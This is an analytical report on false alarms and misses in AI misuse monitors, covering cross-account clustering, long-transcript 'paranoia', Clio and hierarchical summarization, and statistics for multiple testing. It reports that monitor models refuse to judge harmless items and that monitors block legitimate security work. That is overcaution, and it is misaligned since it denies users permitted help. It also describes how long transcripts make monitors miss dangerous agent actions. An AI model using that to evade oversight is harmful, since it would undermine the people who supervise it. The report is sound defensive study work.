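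In the first experiment, participants read about good and bad deeds by members of two animal communities and chose which community a teammate would come from. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportion of good deeds was the same in both. The second experiment used the same design with good and bad news about two companies, and participants chose one to invest in. In the third, participants read two stories about suspicious coincidences and rated the connection between the events from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain".

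| | Neutral answer | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the smaller community | 50% | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 50% | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Average rating of the connection | 4 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

Mai and colleagues interpret the preference for the larger community as an illusion, in which models link what is common (good deeds) with the community they read about most. The first two experiments are weaker evidence for this than they look, because participants could not answer "neither". Preferring the larger community can also be reasonable, because there is more evidence about it. Someone who starts by treating every proportion of good deeds as equally likely should estimate each community's proportion as (good + 1) / (total + 2), which gives 67.9% for the larger community and 66.7% for the smaller. A model that always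 picked the higher estimate would choose the larger community every time.

A control experiment partly answers this objection. In it, the larger community had 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones, which lowers its estimate to 65.4%, below the smaller community's. The four models tested still chose the smaller community only 22–35% of the time. When the two communities had equal numbers of statements, most of the choices were split fairly evenly.

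If this habit of linking the common with the common carried over to monitoring, a model might judge large clusters to be safer, and small clusters more harmful, than their contents justify, because most conversations are harmless. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The coincidences are closer to what a monitor judges. In one story, an employee's boss and a coworker suddenly exchange many emails the day before the employee is refused a promotion. In the other, the families of three construction company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices. Eight of the nine models rated the connections significantly above "uncertain", as did people, but the models' average rating was about a quarter higher than people's. OpenAI's newer models were no more cautious than its older ones. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.44, while GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24.

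The models did respond to evidence. GPT-5.2's average rating fell to 2.55 when the timing was evidence against a connection, and was 6.98 when records confirmed the connection. So GPT-5.2 rated a suggestive coincidence almost as highly as a documented link. An aggregate monitor with this tendency would report many campaigns based on timing alone.

Still, 4 is not obviously the right answer, because competitors who meet and then all raise their prices would interest a competition regulator. The averages also come from only two stories, and asking a model 100 times does not make the stories more representative.

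Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effect, but their average rating of the coincidences was still 11% above people's.

To look for a mechanism, Mai and colleagues examined three small open models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that researchers can label. They compared each model's activity with and without a reminder to consider other explanations and admit uncertainty. With the reminder, features related to weighing evidence were more active and those related to story details were less active. They propose that the models give too much weight to vivid details and too little to analysis. In the two choice experiments, they link the effect to an overall impression based on how often good things appear.

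The comparison alone is weak evidence for this, because a model told to weigh evidence will show more activity related to weighing evidence. The researchers found stronger evidence by adding the difference in activity back into the models without the reminder. The average rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48 in Llama-8B and from 5.12 to 4.04 in Gemma-2-9b. This shows that the features can influence the answer, but not that they caused the original error.

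### Long transcripts

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested monitoring directly. Their transcripts show an AI agent that reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. The researchers lengthened the transcripts with irrelevant email and file searches, and the longest exceeded 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then added one of four violations: a payment to a nearly identical address, a payment to the wrong person, a prohibited payment split into smaller ones, or a payment that broke the user's spending rule. Each malicious transcript had a matching harmless version.

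Seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations, scored the transcripts from 1 (no suspicious activity) to 5 (extremely suspicious). The main measure was the suspicion gap:

suspicion gap = mean score of malicious transcripts − mean score of harmless transcripts

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap shrank as transcripts grew and was close to zero beyond 50,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues report that beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors gave harmless transcripts higher scores than malicious ones, a failure they call paranoia. They think a model that can no longer keep track of events defaults to suspicion or refuses to answer.

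However, the gap between the average scores of malicious and harmless transcripts does not measure false alarms, because it stays the same when both averages rise equally. If the harmless average rises from 2 to 3 and the malicious average from 4 to 5, the gap is still 2, but a monitor with a threshold of 3 now flags many more harmless transcripts. To measure false alarms, an operator needs the share of harmless transcripts that score above the threshold at each length.

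Length was not the only problem, because the gap was small even in short transcripts for payments to the wrong person and payments that broke a spending rule. The split payments are a poor test of padding, because the added searches made up only 6% of the tokens in the longest transcripts, compared with 53–58% for the other violations.

Yang and colleagues improved the results by splitting the task between two model calls. The first reads the whole transcript and extracts the relevant facts into a short ledger, and the second gives the score based only on the ledger. On transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, this raised the gap from about zero to more than 1.5 for most types of violation. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder types.

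The experiment does not show that separating facts from judgement caused the improvement. The extraction prompts were different for each violation and specified what to check, such as whether the recipient matched the user's instruction. Three of the four also required a verdict of pass or fail, so the model did much of the judging in the first step. The ordinary monitor had only general instructions to look for suspicious behaviour. A fairer comparison would give both monitors the same checklist. An aggregate monitor looking for an unfamiliar kind of campaign would not have such a checklist.

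Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) also found that more context raised the false positive rate in *SAFETYDRIFT*. They recorded an AI agent doing office and technical tasks in a simulated environment and had a Claude Haiku model judge each step. The judge flagged 38.2% of the safe recordings when it saw only the current action, and 47.1% when it also saw the three most recent actions. Its detection rate for violations rose from 52.6% to 57.9%. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that context made the judge flag more often without making it better at distinguishing violations from safe behavior.

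That conclusion depends on very few cases. False positives rose from 13 to 16 out of 34 safe recordings, and detected violations rose from 20 to 22 out of 38. Even if the extra context had changed the verdict on only those three safe recordings, a standard test for paired results would give a p-value of 0.25. The more reliable finding is that the false positive rate was high both with and without the extra context. Much of this may come from judging each recording about eight times, since independent errors on only 6% of steps would flag about 38% of recordings.

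Some of the false positives may also be reasonable disagreements with the labels, most of which came from fixed rules about which tools the agent used and how sensitive the files were. The rules could not determine, for example, whether an email contained private data. Dhodapkar and Pishori report much better results for their own monitor, which estimates risk from the type of task and the agent's earlier actions. It detected 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe recordings. But the type of task nearly determined the label. In the full set of 357 recordings, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task would have caught 97% of violations and flagged 12% of safe recordings.

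Long transcripts can also make monitors miss harm. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work were added before them. The effect of length also differs between models. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict the drop.

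These findings are compatible. If a monitor can't tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones when they are very long, its default answer determines which error it makes. A prompt that stresses the danger of missing harm will tend to produce false alarms, and one that requires clear evidence will tend to produce misses. A developer who tries to reduce false alarms on long transcripts only by changing the prompt to require stronger evidence may therefore get misses instead.

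It is unclear how much of this applies to a judge that compares accounts. In the bank-transfer test, the monitor could use the user's instructions to decide whether a payment was wrong, but conversations from 50 accounts have no common instructions. However, a judge that reads short excerpts may never have to process 50,000 tokens at once. The samples were also small, with 20 transcripts for each combination of length and position of the violation. Irrelevant searches also differ from the varied work of real customers, and all seven Claude models are now old.

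### Judges that read about many accounts

Two studies tested models on tasks closer to that of an aggregate monitor, and their results were very different. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven open-weight models could find money laundering in simulated bank data. For each transaction, the model received a text description of the surrounding network, including accounts up to two steps away and the transfers between them.

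Without worked examples, six of the seven models flagged about 98% or more of the harmless cases in one of the two data sets. With examples, false positive rates ranged from 61% to 97% in one data set and from 77% to 98.5% in the other, counting only harmless cases whose network included the transaction in question. Precision was about the same as if the models had flagged every transaction, so an alarm gave almost no information about whether a transaction was harmless.

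Many of the false alarms were for a specific laundering pattern. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B most often reported that an account had gathered money from several others and then sent it out to several more. With examples, it more often reported one account paying many recipients. The transactions were the same in both cases, so the change came from the prompt.

Wrong verdicts often came with detailed explanations. Nitarach and colleagues checked 1,000 answers for reasoning that mentioned features of the network, possible laundering patterns and signs of those patterns. They found all three in 84.5% of the correct answers and 56.2% of the incorrect ones. A reviewer who accepts a cluster because the model's explanation sounds thorough will often accept a false alarm.

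The prompts were seriously flawed, though, because they did not identify which transaction the model was supposed to judge, and about a tenth of the networks did not include that transaction. A model might have detected real laundering elsewhere in the network, and the scoring would have counted that as an error. Nitarach and colleagues have released corrected prompts but have not yet tested models on them. The sample also contained an unusually large share of harmless transactions that resemble laundering.

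*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) reports almost the opposite result with newer models. The test used simulated message boards on which AI agents exchanged 10, 30 or 50 messages. On 2,520 harmful boards, individually innocent facts together supported a forbidden action, such as turning off a security log. Another 2,520 boards were decoys, with similar facts that did not connect because they concerned differently named systems. A further 2,520 supported a permitted action.

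GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon estimated the probability that each board would lead to the forbidden action. At a 50% threshold, neither model raised a false alarm on any of the 5,040 harmless boards, so these models, at least, did not connect facts merely because they looked alike. Astra flagged 66% of the harmful boards and Gemini flagged 95%.

Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 63% of the decoys, so its false positive rate on them is 63% if refusals count as alarms and zero if they don't. Yang and colleagues had the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to judge any of the split-payment transcripts shorter than 40,000 tokens. A monitor needs a rule for refusals, because treating them as evidence of harm could flag every customer who works on a sensitive subject.

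Chidichimo's monitors did raise some false alarms in a second test, where agents wrote their own messages and then made 4,200 decisions, 503 of which broke a rule. The monitors read the messages before each decision and predicted whether the agent would break the rule. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it raised as many alarms as there were violations. At those thresholds, 28% of Astra's alarms and 26% of Gemini's were wrong, which is a false positive rate of about 4% for each. When the monitors also saw what the agent had done, only 2% of their alarms were wrong, so many of the mistakes came from failing to predict the agent's choice rather than from misreading what had happened.

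Better models probably explain some of the difference between the two studies, but the questions also differed. Chidichimo gave the monitors a written policy and asked about one forbidden action, on boards of at most 50 messages. The models in the laundering study had to find any of eight patterns in a large network without knowing which transaction to judge. Aggregate monitoring with an open question about a large cluster is closer to the laundering task, although the judge may be as capable as Astra or Gemini. The message boards also came from one team of agents, not from unconnected people's accounts.

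### A test with only harmless clusters

No published study seems to have tested a cross-account language-model judge on only harmless clusters of real conversations and counted how many it labeled as campaigns. Khilar used harmless groups to test statistical detectors, and the false positive rate that Brown and colleagues measured covers their whole monitor, not just its judge.

Such an experiment needs clusters that can be judged harmless from evidence other than their text. A company could use conversations from customers whose identity and purpose it has verified. It could also collect similar conversations that different accounts held in different years, and remove the dates. These might look like a campaign but are very unlikely to be one. The test should include random groups, unconnected people with a common reason to act alike, and colleagues who openly work together.

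The clusters should go through the same selection as live traffic, because random excerpts would make the test too easy. The judge should see each cluster several times, with the conversations reordered and the question reworded. At least one version should allow the answer "too little evidence", and the results should list refusals separately.

A judge that always output "no campaign" would score perfectly on this test, so the developer would also need a set of real or staged campaigns to measure recall. The developer should mix the two sets together and not indicate in the prompt how many campaigns to expect.

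The harmless set has to be large. If a judge raises no false alarms on 300 independent clusters, the developer can be 95% confident only that the judge's false positive rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 clusters with no false alarms.

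## How have monitors that pool AI conversations performed in tests and in use?

Davis Brown of the University of Pennsylvania led two projects that tested monitors from the first score to the final decision. The first, in 2025, pooled a single user's prompts, and the second, in 2026, pooled conversations across accounts. AI companies run such monitors on real traffic but publish much less about how often theirs are wrong.

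### Pooling one user's prompts

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) simulated users who each sent between 10 and 400 prompts. A classifier scored every prompt, and the monitor kept up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones. A language model then read those prompts and labelled the user harmful or harmless.

When Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, read the prompts, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with pooling. With a much smaller model trained to recognise harmful prompts, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The first figure in each pair seems to measure how well the model ranked single prompts, and the second how well it ranked users, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of pooling.

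The harmless users in this test were unusually hard to recognise as harmless because their prompts came from a set of exam questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity that leading models answer without objection. Ordinary customers would probably cause fewer false alarms because they mostly ask about other things.

Every classifier's false positive rate rose significantly when only a small share of a harmful user's prompts were harmful. The harmless users had not changed, so the monitor probably needed a lower threshold to keep catching the harmful users, and more harmless users then crossed it.

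### How the cross-account monitor works

The 2026 monitor of Brown and colleagues groups conversations by meaning instead of by user. For each request, it goes through these steps:

1. A per-transcript monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspiciousness score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, which the monitor compares with the centre of every existing cluster. The conversation joins the closest cluster and shifts its centre slightly, or starts a new cluster if no centre is close enough.
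3. The cluster's buffer stores suspicious conversations with their scores, without exact duplicates, from most to least suspicious.
4. The monitor decides whether to call a language model as a judge. It does so if the request's own score is high, but not high enough for an outright refusal. It also does so if the cluster has at least k earlier conversations above a minimum score and its k highest scores add up to more than a threshold.
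5. The judge reads the request alongside the most suspicious conversations in the buffer, then allows or refuses it.

Comparing a request with a few cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and the judge reads only a small fraction of requests. For about 99% of requests, the wait is therefore hardly longer than with a per-transcript monitor.

Brown and colleagues instruct the judge to treat harmful steps that recur in different sessions as strong evidence of systematic misuse. This risks the double counting described earlier, because the monitor has already grouped the sessions by similarity. The instructions limit the risk somewhat by forbidding refusals based only on mentions of vulnerabilities or security competitions, and by requiring the judge to allow requests when the evidence is isolated, defensive or educational. Brown and colleagues also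 acknowledge in the prompt that their policy is deliberately conservative and can block legitimate defensive work.

### Results at two levels of harmless traffic

To simulate harmful campaigns, Brown and colleagues had AI agents attempt tasks from security competitions, with each task spread over several conversations. They used these tasks only as stand-ins for real attacks and do not argue that AI systems should refuse them. The harmless traffic came from public recordings of coding agents and web chats. Both the per-transcript monitor and the judge used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, so a current model might do better in either role.

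| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Per-transcript | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Per-transcript | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Per-transcript | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Pooling helped at both levels. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, pooling more than halved the false positive rate that came with catching 85% of campaigns.

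The size of the gain is uncertain because the test used only 50 attack tasks, and the gap between 55% and 65.8% amounts to five or six of them. If the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 65.8% alone would run from about 52% to 77%. Brown and colleagues repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic but no new campaigns. However, both monitors faced the same campaigns, so the difference between them is probably more certain than either figure.

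The cross-account monitor also caught campaigns up to 31% earlier, but part of this gain may come from its higher recall. Brown and colleagues count a missed campaign's full length as its time to detection, so a monitor that misses fewer campaigns looks faster even if it is no quicker on the campaigns both monitors catch. In their comparison at 100 to 1, the cross-account monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and the per-transcript monitor caught 68.3%.

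Adding harmless conversations does not change a per-transcript monitor's recall or false positive rate, because it judges each conversation alone. A cross-account monitor includes those conversations in its clusters, and the highest scores in a cluster rise as the cluster grows. When harmless traffic outnumbered harmful traffic 10 to 1, the cross-account monitor caught roughly 85% of campaigns at a false positive rate of about 3%. At 100 to 1, catching the same share required a rate of 4.30%. Brown and colleagues also report that the advantage of pooling narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large.

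Brabec and colleagues recommend measuring recall and the false positive rate once, then calculating precision for any base rate. This method can give the wrong precision for an aggregate monitor, because both rates can change along with the base rate. A developer would have to test the monitor on about as much traffic as the real service handles, with harm about as rare.

### What the false positive rate means for users

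The test at a ratio of 100 to 1 used 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor refused something in about 400 of the harmless conversations. Even if it also refused something in all 272 harmful ones, only 272 of the roughly 672 conversations with a refusal would be harmful, so precision could not exceed about 40%.

| Setting | Harmless conversations interrupted, of 27,200 | Highest possible precision in the test | Highest possible precision if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
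| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either monitor at 1.47% | 400 | 40% | 0.7% |
| Cross-account monitor at 4.30% | 1,170 | 19% | 0.2% |
| Per-transcript monitor at 9.01% | 2,451 | 10% | 0.1% |

The 65.8% recall is a share of campaigns, each of which counts as caught after a single refusal, so the 31% precision that the formula gives with it is unreliable. Suppose the 272 conversations belonged to 50 campaigns, and the monitor refused something in just one conversation of each campaign it caught. It would then have interrupted 33 harmful conversations and 400 harmless ones, for a precision of 8%. With 50 campaigns, precision could be anywhere from 8% to 40%, and the published rates do not narrow the range.

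Counting by campaign also makes recall easier to achieve by chance. If every campaign had five conversations, a monitor that interrupted 4.30% of all conversations at random would catch about 20% of campaigns, and one that interrupted 9.01% would catch about 38%. Both tested monitors did far better, but readers will overestimate them if they assume a random monitor would catch almost nothing.

On a real service, the larger problem is the low base rate of harmful conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with a 1.47% false positive rate interrupts at least 147 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A service with a million conversations a day would interrupt about 14,700 harmless ones. This assumes the false positive rate stays at 1.47% when harmful conversations become a hundred times rarer. The results at 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 suggest that keeping it there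 would lower recall somewhat.

If the errors were independent, someone who had 100 conversations would have a 77% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. In practice, wrongful refusals would be more common for some people, probably those whose work is close to computer security. The recordings of coding agents and web chats may have included few such people, in which case their false positive rate is higher than the test measured.

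### Old evidence and false alarms

Six testers spent two months trying to get harmful requests past successive versions of the monitor. The testing also showed that ambiguous examples could stay in a cluster's memory too long, which led to a high false positive rate.

For example, three harmless conversations about recovering lost passwords might receive fairly high scores in one week. If they remain in the buffer, every later conversation on that subject joins a cluster already close to its threshold. The judge also reads the same three excerpts with each new request, so a few ambiguous conversations from one week can affect innocent users for months.

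Brown and colleagues responded by removing duplicates from the buffer, sorting the remaining conversations by suspiciousness and showing the judge only the top ones. They do not report how much the false positive rate fell. Removing exact duplicates keeps one repeated message from filling the buffer, but a copy with a different name or date would remain. An ambiguous conversation with a high score can also stay near the top, however old it is, until more suspicious ones displace it. An operator could delete entries after a fixed time, but would then miss some slow campaigns.

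The testers also found that the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Brown and colleagues consider this a strength, and it does improve recall, but the result covers only harmful requests. Repeating the experiment with harmless requests would show whether people who ask about a popular subject also get more refusals as its cluster grows.

### Summaries of summaries

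In Anthropic's hierarchical summarization, a model first reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall usage. The report assigns the usage to a tier of harm and cites representative interactions for a reviewer to check. Sumers and colleagues also prompted the model to flag harms not listed in advance. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

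Anthropic's staff rated 96% of interaction summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries rated "mostly" accurate or complete, meaning that they had minor deficiencies. Summarising the summaries may not average out the errors. If the model mistakes a certain software test for advertising fraud, it will probably make the same mistake in all 200 summaries of a tester's work, and the usage report will describe a consistent pattern of fraud.

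The reviewers handled usage reports differently, reading the report first. If they agreed that it indicated a possible violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the account's other interactions. The random sample shows whether the cited interactions are typical of the account or just the worst ones.

Sumers and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the usage-level classifications against the reviewers' judgements, and rewrote the prompt to improve them. They published neither figure, though they call the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns". The recall figure might have been too high, because a reviewer who saw nothing wrong in a report had no reason to open the conversations. A harmful account with an innocent-looking report could therefore have counted as harmless. Precision is less affected by this problem, because the reviewers checked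 the original conversations before confirming a violation.

An outside test of hierarchical summarization gives a detection rate but no false-alarm rate. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models monitor AI agents carrying out malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall. The monitors were right 77% of the time on average, and hierarchical summarization improved their performance by up to 13%. The main measure was the share of malicious tasks detected, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Each test covered a single task, whereas Anthropic uses the method on an account's whole pattern of use.

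By August 2025, Anthropic was using hierarchical summarization to monitor possible cyber misuse as well as computer use, according to its article *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The article also describes a threat intelligence team that compares signs of abuse, such as sudden spikes in an account's activity, with typical use. It gives no error rates for either method.

### Clio

Clio, another Anthropic system, looks for patterns across many users, whereas hierarchical summarization examines a user in depth (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, describe Clio). A model extracts the topic of each conversation, and a program turns the topics into embeddings and clusters them. Another model gives each cluster a title and a summary. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

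In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio sorts conversations by topic correctly, but not that it can distinguish a campaign from a popular topic.

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which Clio led Anthropic's staff to accounts they then removed. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and no single conversation broke the rules. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. In the third, accounts were reselling access to Claude.

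Anthropic does not generally ban people for a single violation of the kind seen in the role-play case, so the removals depended on its finding that the accounts were coordinating. An identical prompt alone would be weak evidence of coordination. Anthropic's staff investigated the accounts further before reaching their conclusion, but Tamkin and colleagues do not describe what the staff found. Three successes also cannot show how precise Clio is without a count of the suspicious clusters that turned out to be innocent.

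Anthropic has also used Clio to reduce false alarms from its per-transcript monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale of 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers were probably making systematic errors in clusters they flagged much more often than the ratings justified. These clusters included requests for help with job applications, programming questions related to security or networking, and combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* characters.

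A per-transcript monitor cannot reveal this kind of error on its own, because each wrong flag looks like an isolated mistake. But the method depends on accurate ratings. If Claude and the classifiers both misjudge a topic in the same way, their ratings will match and the cluster will not stand out.

Tamkin and colleagues regard Clio's clusters as leads that need further checking. When they wrote, Anthropic took no automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone, partly because this could affect innocent users in a flagged cluster.

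### What developers disclose

Companies describe the campaigns they find in more detail than their detection errors. In its February 2026 report on the harvesting of Claude's answers, Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It had also built tools to detect coordination across large numbers of accounts but did not disclose how many harmless accounts those tools had flagged. Weeks earlier, Google's threat intelligence group had announced that it had disrupted similar attempts to copy Google's models, according to The Hacker News (2026).

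Anthropic's report also shows that a false alarm can be hard to define. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, and its traffic included requests from unrelated customers. A monitor that flagged the whole network would correctly identify the reseller, but some of those customers may have only wanted help with their work. Whether they count as false positives depends on whether the monitor is meant to find fraudulent accounts or harmful users.

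OpenAI limits access to some models when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes certain thresholds. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for software developers, acknowledges that the system may flag legitimate security research and predicts that it will affect "only a small portion of traffic". This prediction doesn't measure the false positive rate or precision, and the affected traffic could still include a large share of security researchers.

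According to the guide, if a company gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organization. A false alarm about one employee could therefore affect hundreds of colleagues, and a count of wrongly suspended organizations would not show how many people were affected.

OpenAI also announced in *Cyber Safety*, a page about the earlier model GPT-5.3-Codex, that it planned to pool less by replacing account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases. Some pooling remained with GPT-5.6. According to an OpenAI help page, extra checks can depend on recent account activity as well as on the request, and some users may see a message about "multiple flags" in their conversations.

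European law requires OpenAI and Anthropic to publish reports on content moderation. Their summaries, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), contain no accuracy figures; the data are in separate templates.

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

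| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Successful appeals as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.37% |

Most of the growth in bans is recent, since the January 2026 edition of the second page lists 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. The share of appeals that succeed has more than doubled since 2024. This could be because Anthropic makes more mistakes, reviews appeals more generously or receives appeals from different people.

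These figures are not enough to calculate the precision of the bans. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, 0.37% of the bans in early 2026 were wrong. If users who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the share was 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true share is probably between the two, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than the operators of fake accounts, but many innocent people still won't appeal. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the number of harmless accounts that Anthropic did not ban.

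Even a precise error rate for all bans would not show how well aggregate monitors work, because the ban totals do not separate accounts that Anthropic found by pooling conversations from those it found in other ways. The totals also cover other violations, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

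## How can a monitor limit false alarms when it makes very many tests?

A monitor that tests 10,000 harmless clusters and flags every p-value of 0.01 or less will raise about 100 false alarms. A stricter threshold reduces the number, and how strict it has to be depends on the aim.

A monitor can limit either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability that a set of tests produces at least one false alarm. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, where the share counts as zero if there are no alarms. A company that bans accounts automatically might want to limit the first rate, while reviewers who can close a file opened by mistake might be content to limit the second.

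### Two corrections on ten clusters

Suppose a monitor tests ten clusters and the operator accepts a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides 10% by the number of tests, so the monitor flags only clusters with a p-value of at most 0.01. Each harmless cluster then has at most a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, is no more than the sum of these chances, so it is at most 10%.

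The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each rank its own limit, which is the rank times 10%, divided by the number of tests.
3. Find the last rank whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Flag that cluster and every cluster with a smaller p-value.

| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged by |
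| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.02 | both |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | neither |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.07 | neither |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | neither |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.09 | neither |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | neither |

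Bonferroni flags two clusters and Benjamini–Hochberg flags five. Benjamini–Hochberg flags every cluster up to the last rank whose p-value is within its limit, so it can flag a cluster that exceeds its own limit. If the third, fourth and fifth p-values were 0.032, 0.035 and 0.04, the third would exceed its limit, but the procedure would still flag that cluster because the fifth p-value would be within its limit.

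Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in their review *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, explain the rule as an estimate of the share of alarms that are false. If all ten clusters were harmless, a threshold of 0.03 would produce 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 false alarms on average. Five clusters are at or below the threshold, so the estimated share is 0.3/5, or 6%. Including the sixth cluster would raise the threshold to 0.2 and the estimate to 2/6, or 33%.

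Benjamini–Hochberg's advantage over Bonferroni depends on how many campaigns there are. With 10,000 clusters, both methods set the limit for the smallest p-value at 0.00001. If ten campaigns all have very small p-values, Benjamini–Hochberg relaxes the limit to 0.0001, but for a lone campaign the limit stays at 0.00001.

A false discovery rate of 10% also doesn't guarantee that 90% of alarms are right. Suppose the monitor runs the procedure once a week and there is one campaign in 100 weeks. In the other 99 weeks every alarm is false, so the share of false alarms is 100% in a week with any alarms and 0 in a week with none. An average of 10% therefore allows about ten weeks of false alarms for each campaign. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, equate control of the false discovery rate with a lower bound on precision,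 but this holds only if most batches contain something to find or the rate covers the whole history of alarms.

### What dependence does to the guarantees

Bonferroni's guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other, because its proof only adds up probabilities. The usual proof for Benjamini–Hochberg requires independent tests or a form of positive dependence defined in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Roughly, a higher p-value for one harmless cluster must not make high p-values for other clusters less likely. A monitor can break this condition when it puts each conversation in only one cluster, since a suspicious conversation that joins one cluster is missing from another.

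A version that works however the tests depend on one another divides the 10% by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For ten clusters the sum is 2.93, which lowers the rate to 3.4%, and the procedure keeps only two of the five. For 10,000 clusters the sum is 9.8, so the limits are about ten times stricter.

Even if the guarantee holds, dependence between tests can make false alarms arrive together. If a monitor raises no false alarms for nine weeks and then only false alarms in an exam week, the weekly share of alarms that are false still averages 10%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that existing methods mostly control only this average, and it derives bounds on the share itself.

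### P-values from harmless traffic

Both procedures need valid p-values, which means that a harmless cluster has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less, at most a 5% chance of getting 0.05 or less, and so on for every other level. A formula such as the binomial gives valid p-values only if its assumptions hold, and they usually don't for clusters of similar conversations.

An operator can avoid the formula by using harmless traffic as a reference. The operator runs the whole pipeline on traffic known to be harmless, including the grouping and the choice of the worst excerpts, and records the score of each resulting cluster. If there are n reference clusters, the conformal p-value of a new cluster is

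p = (1 + number of reference clusters that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 999 reference clusters, four of which score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. This p-value is valid because a harmless new cluster from the same kind of traffic is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 0.5% chance of being among the top five. This is true whatever the distribution of the scores. Even a useless score gives valid p-values, though they will rarely be small for real campaigns.

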